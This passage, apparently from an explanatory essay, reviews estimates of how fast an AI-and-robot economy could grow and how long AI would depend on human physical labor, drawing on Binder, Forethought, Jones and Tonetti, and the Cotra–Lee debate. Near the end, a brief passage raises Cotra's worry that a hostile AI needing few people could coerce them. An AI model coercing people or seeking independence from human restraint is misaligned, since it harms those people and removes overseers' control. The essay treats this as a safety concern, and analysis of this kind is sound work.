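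The results don't seem specific to the United States. Using coarser data and assuming free labor and current hours, Binder gets rates of 0.54 a year for the US, 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France. He found no reliable data for China but expects its rate to be somewhat higher, because Chinese industry uses more labor and less machinery.

### Growth with different production methods

All of these figures assume that robots would make things the way American factories did in 2017. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calls this assumption conservative, because those factories suit human workers at human wages. Later in the same series of posts, he allowed other production methods, but only ones that exist now or existed in the past. His central range for the growth rate was then 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling about every four to eight months.

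Part of the improvement comes from leaving out things that only people need, such as office buildings, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Binder is most confident about this change. With fast construction, this change alone gives a growth rate of 0.88 a year, or a doubling time of nine and a half months.

Another change is to build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold over the 30-year life of a machine. The machine's later years add almost nothing to growth, so it would be better to build a flimsier one and use the saved steel elsewhere.

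Cheap robot labor would also make some old methods attractive again. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery for each ton of steel. American industry has replaced workers with equipment over the decades since. That makes sense when workers are expensive, but it slows growth when equipment is the limit. When Binder let his model choose among methods from five different years between 1947 and 2017, the modeled growth rose substantially.

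Better management contributed only modestly. Binder estimates that AI could close about a third of the productivity gap between plants, and that half of this gain would come from saving labor, which robots would already have made cheap. Forethought's cut by a factor of two to four looks very generous by comparison.

The range of four to eight months is less certain than the figure of about a year. Binder calls his list of changes a "grab bag" and says that several depend on uncertain assumptions, such as how flimsy a machine can be. He also hasn't recalculated the effect of resource depletion for the new methods. Eight or nine months seems defensible if industry gets a few years to redesign its factories, but reaching four months would require nearly every change on the list to work.

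### Why later doublings could be faster

Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. This pattern is called an experience curve when unit cost falls by a similar percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Forethought assumes that halving the cost of robots and other machines doubles their growth rate, so the curve determines how quickly growth speeds up.

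Forethought found no trustworthy data for robots, so it collected estimates for other industries:

| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Farming | 2–10 |

The figure for farming comes from a paper that counts cumulative research spending instead of units produced. Forethought thinks the two would rise roughly together, since doubling the number of robots would double the data and the chances to experiment.

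From this evidence, Forethought expects the robot stock to double one to five times for each doubling of its growth rate. If the first doubling takes T years and the growth rate doubles after every n doublings, the k-th doubling takes:

T × 2^(−(k − 1) / n)

Starting from a doubling time of one year, a thousandfold increase (ten doublings) would go like this:

| Doublings of the stock per doubling of the growth rate | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
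|---|---|---|
| No learning | 10 years | 1 year |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 3.4 months |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 1.5 months |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 17 hours |

Nobody could double the world's robot factories in 17 hours, as the bottom row implies, so a learning rate that looks reasonable for one or two doublings can't continue for ten. Forethought extrapolates to 100 trillion humanoids, about as many as 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth could power, and gets doubling times from a few days down to less than a second. It bases its upper limit on speed on biology instead. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought settles on a doubling time of days or weeks.

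A more basic problem is that the curve depends on the number of robots produced. Manufacturers have made few humanoids so far, so cumulative production could double many times in a few years. Steelmakers and builders have been producing for much longer, so another year's output adds little to their experience, yet their costs matter more to the growth rate. In Binder's calculation for emergency operation, making robots and computing free would raise growth only from 0.79 to 0.85 a year. Halving the cost of robots would therefore fall far short of doubling the growth rate unless buildings, machine tools and power stations became cheaper too. Forethought mentions this as a big uncertainty.

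Three doublings may be a fair guess for the whole economy, but only if all its physical capital doubles each time. AI research could also lower costs before production has expanded much, in which case the experience curve would underestimate the fall in costs.

### Energy payback

A commenter on Forethought's note raised the energy needed to make solar panels. The energy payback time is how long a power source must run to produce the energy that went into building it. It limits growth:

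maximum growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

An energy payback time of one year, which is typical of present solar panels, would allow continuously compounded growth of at most 100% a year, or doubling every 8.3 months. That would rule out the fastest estimates but not a doubling time of a year. In practice the limit would be tighter, because robots and factories would need some of the energy too.

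Binder finds that energy is the tightest constraint with present technology. When he replaced fossil fuels in his model with large solar farms, the power industry took 1.6 years to produce as much as had gone into it. Maximum growth fell from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, and the lower rate means doubling every 17 months. These figures already exclude equipment that only human workers need.

This weakens Binder's main range of 14 to 9 months, which fits an economy that keeps burning fossil fuels better than one that stops. His allowance for mining and fuel costs lowers growth in emergency operation from 0.79 to 0.70, but his own calculations for a fully electric economy give 0.45 with solar panels and batteries and 0.50 with nuclear power, even at the prices projected for 2030. The solar case includes only four hours of storage, and Binder agreed with a reader who objected that this is too little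 for a reliable supply. With the same construction lags as before, these rates would fall to roughly 0.40 to 0.44, which means doubling in 19 to 21 months. If households consumed as much as Binder assumes, doubling would take about three years.

In the longer run, solar panels could take much less than a year to generate the energy used to make them. Another commenter pointed out that duckweed, a small water plant, can double in a day or two, so no law of physics sets the limit at a year. Binder worked out a more practical version with thinner panels. Today's panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. A panel that had to last only one year could be much thinner, and in an economy that doubled every few months it would have reproduced itself several times before it failed. By his estimate, a system of such panels with batteries and 1,000 km of power lines would generate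 the energy used to build it in about ten days. After including the factories and the delays in building them, he estimated that the shortest possible doubling time ranged from 9 to 23 days across the four designs he studied.

That limit applies only to energy, and something else would probably hold the economy back first. Nobody has built such a system, and it relies on perovskite tandem solar cells, which companies don't yet make on a large scale. During the first few doublings, robots would more likely install panels similar to today's.

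### Metals, oil and chips

Metals get harder to mine as the best ore runs out, and copper is the most important case. Binder estimates that an economy ten times the present size would need about 3.3 times as much mining equipment for each ton of copper. But mining is such a small part of industry that this hardly affects growth. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much equipment, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year. Manufacturers could also use aluminum instead of copper for most wiring.

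Oil is a bigger problem. About 1,500 billion barrels remain recoverable, and Binder estimates that doubling the world's physical capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion. An economy five times the present size would need more oil than can be recovered. Natural gas would last longer and coal much longer, but burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate. The oil shortage is another reason to use the slower growth rates for an electric economy.

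Robot production is particularly vulnerable to a shortage of dysprosium, a rare-earth metal used in the strong magnets of many electric motors. Binder thinks mining each ton might take seven times as much equipment in an economy ten times larger. Mining companies would have to dig up large amounts of other rare earths and throw most of them away. Robot designers could use ordinary ferrite magnets instead, but these store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so the motors would be heavier or weaker.

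Forethought argues that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used materials more efficiently or got better at mining. That record is encouraging, but industry had decades to make those changes while the economy grew by a few percent a year. An economy that doubled every year would have to open mines and redesign products much faster. Binder's calculation accounts for the extra cost of poorer ore better than for the time needed to open a new mine.

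Some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* expected computer chips to be the bottleneck because chip plants are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for long delays by building more plants at once. He acknowledged that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a broader industry in his data. His figures also assume that one server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 workers. This assumption comes from an estimate of the human brain's computing power whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. Binder agrees that if AI workers needed a thousand times more computing power, growth could be much slower until they became more efficient.

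### Would people want this much growth?

A maximum growth rate is an upper limit, not a forecast. When Vasco Grilo reposted a podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), he commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it is. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) were similarly cautious in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They found such growth plausible but didn't think the evidence justified high confidence.

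One of Binder's readers asked who would buy all the goods if people remained in control, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Other readers answered that countries might compete in an arms race, which has no natural limit. Ordinary demand would also last for a while, since Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is over three doublings, which would take roughly three to seven years if output doubled every one to two years.

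## How long would the change from human to robot labor take?

The doubling times in the last section apply to an economy that already has the right proportions of steel mills, machine builders and power stations. The United States makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal, so output could not start doubling every year even if robots could do every job tomorrow. Binder estimates that during this adjustment the first doubling would take roughly four to five years and the second about half as long.

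### A simple version of the change

Suppose investors set up a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The existing economy, with yearly output Y, also puts a share f of that output into the new sector each year. If the sector's capital, K, can grow at a rate g by itself, then:

dK/dt = gK + fY

Starting from K = 0, the solution is:

K(t) = (fY / g)(e^(gt) − 1)

If each dollar of yearly output takes k dollars of capital, the new sector produces K / k a year. Total output has doubled once the new sector makes as much as the old economy, which happens when K = kY. Substituting this and solving for t gives the time to the first doubling:

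t = (1 / g) ln(1 + gk / f)

Binder puts the upper limit on f at about 13%. American private investment is about 18% of GDP, but only 13% of GDP goes into physical capital, and most of the rest of the economy makes things that an automated factory can't use. At that share, he finds that output doubles in about five years. If investors put in only 0.1%, output still doubles in about twelve years.

Round values of g = 0.6 and k = 3 come close to both answers. The table uses k = 3 throughout and shows how the time changes with the other two numbers:

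| Share of existing output invested (f) | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 5% | 9.8 years | 6.0 years | 4.5 years |
| 1% | 15.0 years | 8.7 years | 6.2 years |
| 0.1% | 22.7 years | 12.5 years | 8.8 years |

At g = 0.6, cutting the investment by a factor of 130 makes the wait less than three times as long. A sector that starts with half as much money is only about one doubling, or 1.2 years, behind. So a few determined investors, or one country, could start the process without much help from others.

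The formula wrongly assumes that the existing economy can supply whatever the new sector wants to buy. The 13% includes housing, and homebuilders can't immediately switch to building steel mills. If all the machine-tool makers are already busy, spending more on machine tools mostly raises their price.

### The 71-industry model

Binder's fuller model keeps track of these limits. It uses the same kind of government tables as his growth-rate calculation but groups the economy into 71 industries instead of 398, because the detailed version takes too long to solve. An imaginary planner decides at each moment how much each industry produces and how much new equipment it gets, under two restrictions:

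1. No industry can produce more than its installed equipment allows.
2. For each good, new equipment, replacements for worn-out equipment and consumption can't add up to more than what is left after industries have used their materials.

The planner also has to keep consumption and net exports at today's level, so nobody gets poorer during the change. Without this constraint, the fastest route would be to stop making food and build machine tools instead.

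The planner's final goal makes little difference, according to a result in economics called the turnpike theorem. A driver going a long way should get on the motorway early and leave it near the end, even if it isn't on the direct route. Similarly, a planner who wants as many shoes as possible in 20 years should first build up machinery, metals and construction, and switch to shoes only near the end.

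Machinery and metals double within months because the United States makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities, which are mostly electricity, take the longest of the industries that matter for growth. Utilities are already a large part of the economy, so there are fewer spare resources to redirect to them, and power stations need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output.

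Binder uses utilities as his measure of the economy's size, since everything else needs energy. This is a cautious choice for robots and machinery, which grow sooner. The times for utilities are:

| Utilities output | Free labor, present hours | Robots and computing at cost, present hours | Robots and computing at cost, around-the-clock operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
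| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Paying for the robots adds only a few months to any of these times. Running plants for more hours saves almost two years on the first doubling. In the last column, the second doubling takes 1.4 years and the third takes 1.1 years, which is close to the fastest rate the economy could sustain.

Some of the two years saved probably comes from using existing plants more fully. The data in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* show American utilities running at 73% of capacity, so full use would give 37% more output with no new power stations. Much of the spare capacity is available at night, when demand is low, and factories could use it by running night shifts. But grid operators keep some of it in reserve for hot afternoons and breakdowns, so factories couldn't safely use it all.

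### Construction time and saving

These times assume that a new power station works the day someone pays for it. Binder then adds a delay between the two, and also limits how much of its output the country saves and invests. With plants running around the clock, utilities double in:

| Most that the country saves | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
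| 50% of output | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% of output | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range, and later summarized the result as electricity doubling in about four years and again in another two.

A half-year delay adds about 1.7 years, more than three times its length, because machine plants have to be built before the equipment for power stations. Cutting the average delay from a year to half a year would bring the first doubling about a year and a half sooner.

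The model applies the same delay to every industry. That delay is probably too short for the power industry, where large projects often take several years and new transmission lines can take longer. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives each industry its own delay and gets a maximum growth rate of 0.68 a year, slightly above the 0.63 from a simpler treatment. This suggests that using a single delay doesn't overstate long-run growth. But the time to double electricity depends directly on how long power projects take, so an average across industries would understate the effect of power delays.

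Saving has a limited effect on the speed of the change. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. With no construction delay, utilities would still double in under six years if the country saved only 20%. That case is the closest to present American investment, so a time of four to five years would require people to invest much more than they do now. Returns on a robot factory would be high enough to make this likely, though a government could slow the change by taxing the profits to pay for public consumption.

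Binder also tried letting living standards rise during the change. They can't rise immediately, because several industries already sell everything they can spare to consumers. When he let consumption grow after the first year, one of his more demanding cases took 3.2 years to double utilities instead of 2.4.

Tearing down or converting existing buildings and machines would do little to speed up the change to robot labor. The country has roughly $50 trillion of them, but most are in use, and much of what a robot economy wouldn't need is housing. Even if the planner could recover the full value of whatever it scrapped, it would save a few months at most. The case for converting car plants still holds, because a few converted plants can make a big difference to the tiny robot industry, even though they would barely affect the country's supply of electricity.

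### How many robots, and when

The model begins with almost no robots. If plants run around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Between those years it doubles about once a year, which would turn 20 million into 320 million. At Binder's price of $30,000 each, 20 million robots cost $600 billion, a little over 1% of the value of the country's existing buildings and equipment.

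Binder finds this broadly similar to Epoch's forecast of robot production. Reaching 20 million robots in four years means making an average of 5 million a year, and Binder cites Epoch's finding that 5 to 15 million humanoids a year would be plausible in 2030 under aggressive assumptions about a demand shock. The two methods are quite different, so their agreement gives both estimates some support.

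Binder's model is weaker evidence about the first two years, however. Its robot numbers don't include construction delays, though Binder acknowledges that the first robot factories would take time to open. The model also divides the economy into only 71 industries and groups gear makers with the rest of machinery, so it can expand machinery output within months even if the necessary gear-grinding machines don't exist.

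Other omissions could make the estimate too short or too long. Investors might take a while to switch to robot factories, and builders would still be learning how to use robot crews. But industry may already have shifted toward automation and machinery by the time AI can do everything, so the change could start from a better position than today's economy would give it. Binder modeled neither effect because he thought the assumptions would be as uncertain as the construction delays. He also wrote the technical appendices with heavy AI assistance and describes them as less polished than the main text.

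### Where AI-directed workers fit in

Binder's model does not include the first of Forethought's three stages, in which people do physical work under AI direction. Binder assumes that robots can do any worker's job from the first day. But his model starts with hardly any robots, so in practice people would have to keep the existing plants running at first.

People would also have to work the extra shifts. The fastest result, 2.4 years, assumes factories run day and night from the start, before there are enough robots to staff them. American manufacturing employs nearly 13 million people. Tripling its hours would take up to 26 million more workers, or about 6.5 million robots if each does the work of four people. In the model, there wouldn't be that many robots to spare for years, so this result partly depends on human labor that Binder doesn't model.

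Binder expects that if AI capable of all cognitive work arrived today, investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, idle factories would increase production, and more people might take factory jobs while the boom lasted. AI direction would make the extra shifts easier to staff. Those shifts could shorten the first doubling by at most 1.9 years, from 4.3 years to 2.4, and only if factories found the workers immediately.

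These figures also provide a check on the tenfold gain that Forethought suggests could arrive "within a few years". Free labor should be at least as useful as ordinary labor that has become more productive. But even with free labor, at present working hours, utilities take 4.1 years to double their output and 7.2 years to reach eight times its present level. A tenfold rise in all physical output within a few years would therefore require AI to get much more out of machines and energy too. Some goods could grow that fast because they use little power or come from industries with plenty of idle equipment, but electricity probably couldn't.

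AI-directed workers could also build some of the automated factories before robots were ready to staff them. The simple formula can include this head start. If automated plant worth b times a year's output already exists when the change begins, the first doubling takes:

t = (1 / g) ln[(gk + f) / (gb + f)]

With g = 0.6, k = 3 and f = 13%, a head start worth 10% of a year's output shortens the wait from 4.5 to 3.9 years, and one worth 50% shortens it to 2.5 years. At the same rate of investment, the smaller head start would take about nine months to build, longer than the roughly seven months it saves, so it is worth building only while waiting for better robots. If good robots were already available, investors would do better to start using them.

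AI direction could delay the change too. Factories designed for people have wide aisles, workbenches and lighting, and owners would have to refit them later to get the full benefit of robots. If AI made human workers very productive, an owner might postpone buying robots for a few years. The workers would earn more and spend much of it, which would leave less to invest. In Binder's model, lowering the country's maximum savings rate from 50% to 30% makes the first doubling take a year longer when there is a half-year construction delay. Millions of people with newly well-paid factory jobs might also vote for rules that protect them.

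I expect the extra shifts to matter more than these delays at the start, because extra shifts need no new buildings. That could change later, when robots would be competing with a large, well-paid human workforce.

### What if a few tasks resist automation?

Everything so far assumes that robots and AI can do every necessary task. Many economists think a few tasks that are hard to automate would hold back the rest. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) make this objection precise in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They model production as a set of tasks that must all be done. If one task falls behind, doing more of the others helps less and less, so they call the scarce tasks "weak links".

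Their result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here applies to tasks instead of labor and machines. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while the output of the other tasks stays the same. When σ is below 1, total output rises only by a factor of:

(1 / share of costs in the other tasks)^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 as their main value. If AI did a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity, total output would rise by less than a fifth (1.5^0.43 ≈ 1.19). If it did 95% of the work, output would rise 3.6-fold (20^0.43). After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining 5%, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

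They also simulate a gradual version, in which machines take over more tasks as they improve. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

These numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over, and they call this measurement "heroic". The results also depend heavily on σ. At 0.5, automating 95% of the work would raise output 20-fold instead of 3.6-fold.

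Binder argues that if automation took over 19 of every 20 tasks, the workers it freed could move to the remaining one. Production could then grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and he thinks engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then.

The two sides reach different numbers largely because Jones and Tonetti's simple calculation leaves the output of the remaining tasks unchanged. If people start out evenly spread across the tasks and then all move into the last 5%, they can do 20 times as much of it. The two effects multiply:

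| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Rise in output if the remaining tasks don't expand | Rise if all freed workers move into them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | none | 20x |
| 0.3 | 3.6x | 72x |
| 0.5 | 20x | 400x |

The table assumes unlimited machines, so it shows only the upper limit set by human labor. Binder's figure of 20 is in the top row, which uses the most pessimistic assumption about substitution. If workers can move, his reply is sound and slightly cautious.

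It would also give engineers some time. A 20-fold increase is about 4.3 doublings, which would take utilities a little over six years in Binder's fastest case and about a decade with a half-year construction delay and 50% saving.

The two sides also measure different things, GDP in one case and industrial growth in the other. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include caring for a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sports and rewiring a renovated building. The first three count toward GDP but don't limit how fast factories can build more factories. A country could have 20 times as much steel and electricity while its GDP rose much less, because people would spend most of their money on the services that stayed scarce. Factories need electrical work too, so a shortage of electricians would slow both kinds of growth.

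The sources disagree less about the eventual outcome. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes once machines can do every task. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by economists, accepts that bottlenecks matter but finds that automating new tasks quickly enough can offset them. It adds that explosive growth could still take many decades to appear if the feedback is barely strong enough to produce it.

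### Skills and places

Binder's reply treats workers as interchangeable. A laid-off accountant can probably learn to carry materials around a building site within a day. But most people couldn't safely replace a damaged high-voltage transformer, even with an AI system talking them through every step.

For a task that needs particular skills, the room for growth is:

people able to do the task where it is needed / people doing it now

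If a task now takes 5% of workers, the limits are:

| Share of all workers who could do the task | Growth before people run short |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20x |
| 50% | 10x |
| 20% | 4x |
| 10% | 2x |

In the bottom row, the shortage would arrive with the first doubling, which comes two to five years after the start in most of Binder's cases, so engineers would have much less time to automate the task than one would expect from the 20-fold figure.

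A task that employs few people can still limit growth. Suppose only one worker in 1,000 splices high-voltage cable, and one in 500 knows how. Output that depends on new cables could then at most double until more splicers were trained. Training enough of them would be easy with enough warning. But if training takes two years and the economy is doubling every year, employers have to start training now for four times today's needs.

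AI instruction is most useful here. An AI system that let ordinary electricians do specialist work would move the task up the table, and raising the share of workers who can do it from 10% to 20% would gain one doubling. The gain would be smaller for jobs that depend on manual skill built through practice.

Workers' location can limit the transition as much as their skills. A new copper mine in a desert needs people at the mine, and retrained office workers in Ohio may not want to move there. High pay would attract some of them, though somebody would first have to build housing, roads and a water supply. Remote control could help with other jobs. Binder points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s and have used remote-controlled submersibles to build structures underwater. If a machine has good enough hands and lacks only human judgment,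 its operator can live anywhere with a fast connection. But AI is good at judgment in this scenario, so it would already have taken over most of those jobs, leaving people mostly with tasks that need human hands on site.

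## How long would AI still depend on people for physical work?

AI's dependence on people has three degrees, which differ in what those people have to know:

1. AI needs skilled people. This is the situation today, when chip plants and power grids rely on technicians whose knowledge no AI system fully has.
2. AI needs unskilled people who follow instructions. AI systems have the knowledge, and people contribute their hands.
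3. AI needs no one, which makes it self-sufficient.

AI direction would end the need for skilled people earlier, because an AI system could talk almost anyone through much of a technician's work. The AI would still rely completely on people who follow instructions, but they are much easier to find than technicians, so a strike by a small group of experts could no longer stop production.

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, uses a thought experiment to define when AI would stop depending on people for physical work. AI is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain the power stations and data centers just to keep the AI running. For the AI to grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers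 into chips and build new power plants.

The definition depends on both what AI can do and which machines are already in place. If people were still repairing the grid by hand when they died, an AI that knew how to operate repair robots might not have time to build them before the grid failed.

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes between AI needing people and benefiting from them. She calls machines "adequate" in an industry once they can produce anything at all without people, even if output falls catastrophically. They reach "supremacy" when human help only makes the results worse, as it now does in chess. Self-sufficiency is much closer to adequacy than to supremacy. So millions of people could still have useful jobs in chip plants and power stations after AI had stopped needing them.

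### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in Asterisk magazine, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee gave very different estimates of when self-sufficient AI would arrive. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years, and had written in January 2026 that it might arrive within five. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gave a median of 50 years. He put the chance that it arrives within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never arrives at 10% or 20%.

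Lee's main reason is that physical machines spread slowly even when they work. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He knows of no hardware breakthrough that they lacked, and suspects that maintenance and thin profit margins held them back. For humanoids, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first prototype that matches a person to 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots. He thinks nobody is close to that prototype.

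Starship's delivery robots are a good reason not to trust demonstrations. They are weaker evidence about factories, because a robot that replaces a factory worker can earn far more than one that delivers food.

Cotra expects companies to automate physical work while they improve AI. She asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if robots had good bodies and their production doubled every year. (Yearly doubling from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 would give about 16 million in 2035.) Lee agreed that production and cost become predictable once such a trend has started, but doubted that reliability does. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly, and it turned out to be very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

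They disagree less about AI-directed labor. Lee accepts that an AI system could run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces "a decade or longer" before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. His skepticism about robots therefore implies a long period of AI-directed labor.

Cotra's forecasts imply a shorter period of dependence. In Planned Obsolescence, she expects AI to become able to continue AI research without people within a couple of years. She thinks it could contribute more than people do after another couple of years, and do better without them within a year after that. From then on, physical production would mostly depend on installing AI in enough places and making enough robots. The three research milestones add up to about five years, so if AI took ten years to become self-sufficient, it would need people for physical work for roughly another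 five. This is only a rough inference, since AI might be able to direct manual workers well before it outperforms every researcher.

### Thousands of people or tens of millions

Cotra also asked Lee about a stage when a thousand unskilled people, directed by AIs, could sustain an AI population. Lee agreed that this kind of arrangement would come well before full self-sufficiency but thought it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra said she was imagining millions of robots doing most of the work, with thousands of people handling the remaining odd tasks. Lee still disagreed, because somebody has to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables, and if a mine in Chile needs a person, that person has to be in Chile. He later said he didn't know whether the number of people needed was in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

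Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people. Suppose the number is 30 million. If robots took over 95% of their work, the rest would be full-time work for 1.5 million people. At 99%, it would be full-time work for 300,000. Robots would have to do 99.99% of the work to bring the number down to 3,000.

Lee expects robots to take over 95% to 99% of human jobs before they reach 100%, which by this arithmetic leaves far fewer than tens of millions of people. But his point about location raises the number, because a mine that needs a person for five minutes a day still needs someone who lives nearby. A growing AI economy would also have more mines. For most of the period, several hundred thousand to a few million people seems more defensible than either of their figures.

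Lee had another argument against the low number. If AI needed only a thousand human bodies, it could replace them with poor robots that broke down every week. The number of robots that factories would have to make each year is:

robots a year = bodies needed / working life in years

| Bodies needed | Robots last a week | Robots last a year | Robots last five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
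| 300,000 | 16 million | 300,000 | 60,000 |
| 30 million | 1.6 billion | 30 million | 6 million |

The table assumes one robot per person and no repairs. In 2026, makers have been shipping humanoids at a rate of about 50,000 a year, nearly enough for the top left cell. So if robots could do the tasks, AI wouldn't depend on a thousand people for long. If robots had to replace millions of people, their durability would matter a great deal.

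The number of people AI needs also affects how well needing them would restrain a hostile AI. Cotra worries that once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, it could coerce them or find enough willing ones. She wants someone to map the whole system that produces AI, from mines to chip plants, and track how many people it couldn't run without.

### Do robots lack brains or bodies?

Forethought expects robots to lag behind AI's cognitive abilities because of scarce data, slower hardware progress and long production times. It bases its guess about hardware progress on figures from Goldman Sachs, which had forecast that robot costs would fall by only 15% to 20% a year but later estimated that they had recently fallen by 40% a year.

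In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, Binder thinks present robot bodies would mostly be good enough if a capable AI controlled them. His evidence is robots that people operate remotely. If a person wearing a headset can get a robot to load a dishwasher and fold laundry, as the humanoid NEO did in a Wall Street Journal test, then the robot's body is capable of those tasks and only the control is missing. He expects an AI that can do every remote job to learn to operate robots too, much as people learn to operate unfamiliar machines.

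Binder also used O*NET, a database of the tasks in American occupations, to estimate how much of the work needs a body. He considered only the jobs that an economy would need in order to build more factories and robots:

| Type of work | Share of labor |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary in an automated economy, or possible to do remotely | more than half |
| Operating vehicles and other machines | 6% |
| Reading instruments and inspecting things | 8% |
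| Moving and handling things | 33% |

About half of the hands-on work is in factories, where engineers can arrange the workplace to suit machines. Another 32% is outdoor work, such as construction, and the rest is maintenance and repair. These shares count the people doing each kind of work and don't show how much depends on it. Installation, maintenance and repair make up only about 6% of all labor by Binder's count, but a factory stops if nobody can do them.

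Lee is more worried about hands, balance and durability. He acknowledged that his view probably came partly from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks writes that nobody has made a hand with jointed fingers that is strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Most robots still use two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s.

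Brooks's main argument is that robots lack good data on touch. Speech and image recognition improved enormously when computers learned from large collections of examples, but engineers already had good ways to record sound and pictures. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people use them constantly to adjust their grip. Companies such as Tesla and Figure train humanoids largely on videos of people's hands, which don't show the forces involved. In 2025, Brooks predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

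Brooks describes a Swedish experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Brooks takes this as evidence that dexterity depends heavily on touch. Binder concludes the opposite, because people with numb fingers can still pick things up. He adds that people who have lost an arm can farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch.

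A robot four times slower than a person might be acceptable. If it worked all 168 hours of the week, it would do as much as a person does in 42 hours. The slower speed would be a problem at a station that sets the pace for a whole production line, unless the factory added more robots there.

Later events have also supported Binder's view of robot hands. Brooks cited a list of 15 everyday tasks from his colleague Benjie Holson, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, to show what robots couldn't do. According to Binder, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of these tasks within a few months, using cameras and simple grippers. Holson then posted a harder list, which robots have not completed. Succeeding once in a demonstration also doesn't show that a robot could succeed thousands of times in a row, as factory work requires.

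Binder's case is weaker on durability. He admits that the remote-control recordings contain few forceful tasks and that videos are weak evidence of reliability. He calls building tougher bodies "ordinary engineering", since industrial arms already lift more than two tons and work in foundries. But those arms are heavy and fixed in place, while a humanoid needs similar toughness in a body that can walk. People with a hook for a hand are also a limited comparison, because they still have shoulders that last for decades.

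Lee and Binder are closer than they first appear. Lee said that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, Binder guesses that robots would fail at a few percent of tasks if someone had to automate everything today. These tasks mainly involve handling loose cables and working by feel where nobody can see, such as reaching a connector behind a panel. New factories could avoid many of them by using parts that machines can plug together. Existing power grids and chip plants would still require many of them for years, and AI would depend on those plants at first.

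### What robots did in factories in 2026

The best evidence on these questions comes from a Chinese workshop that makes wheel bearings for cars. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, about a dozen humanoid robots there have handled over 60,000 parts in a year, with a success rate above 98%. They take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 seconds for a skilled worker. They needed about 15,000 practice attempts before they could grip the parts steadily.

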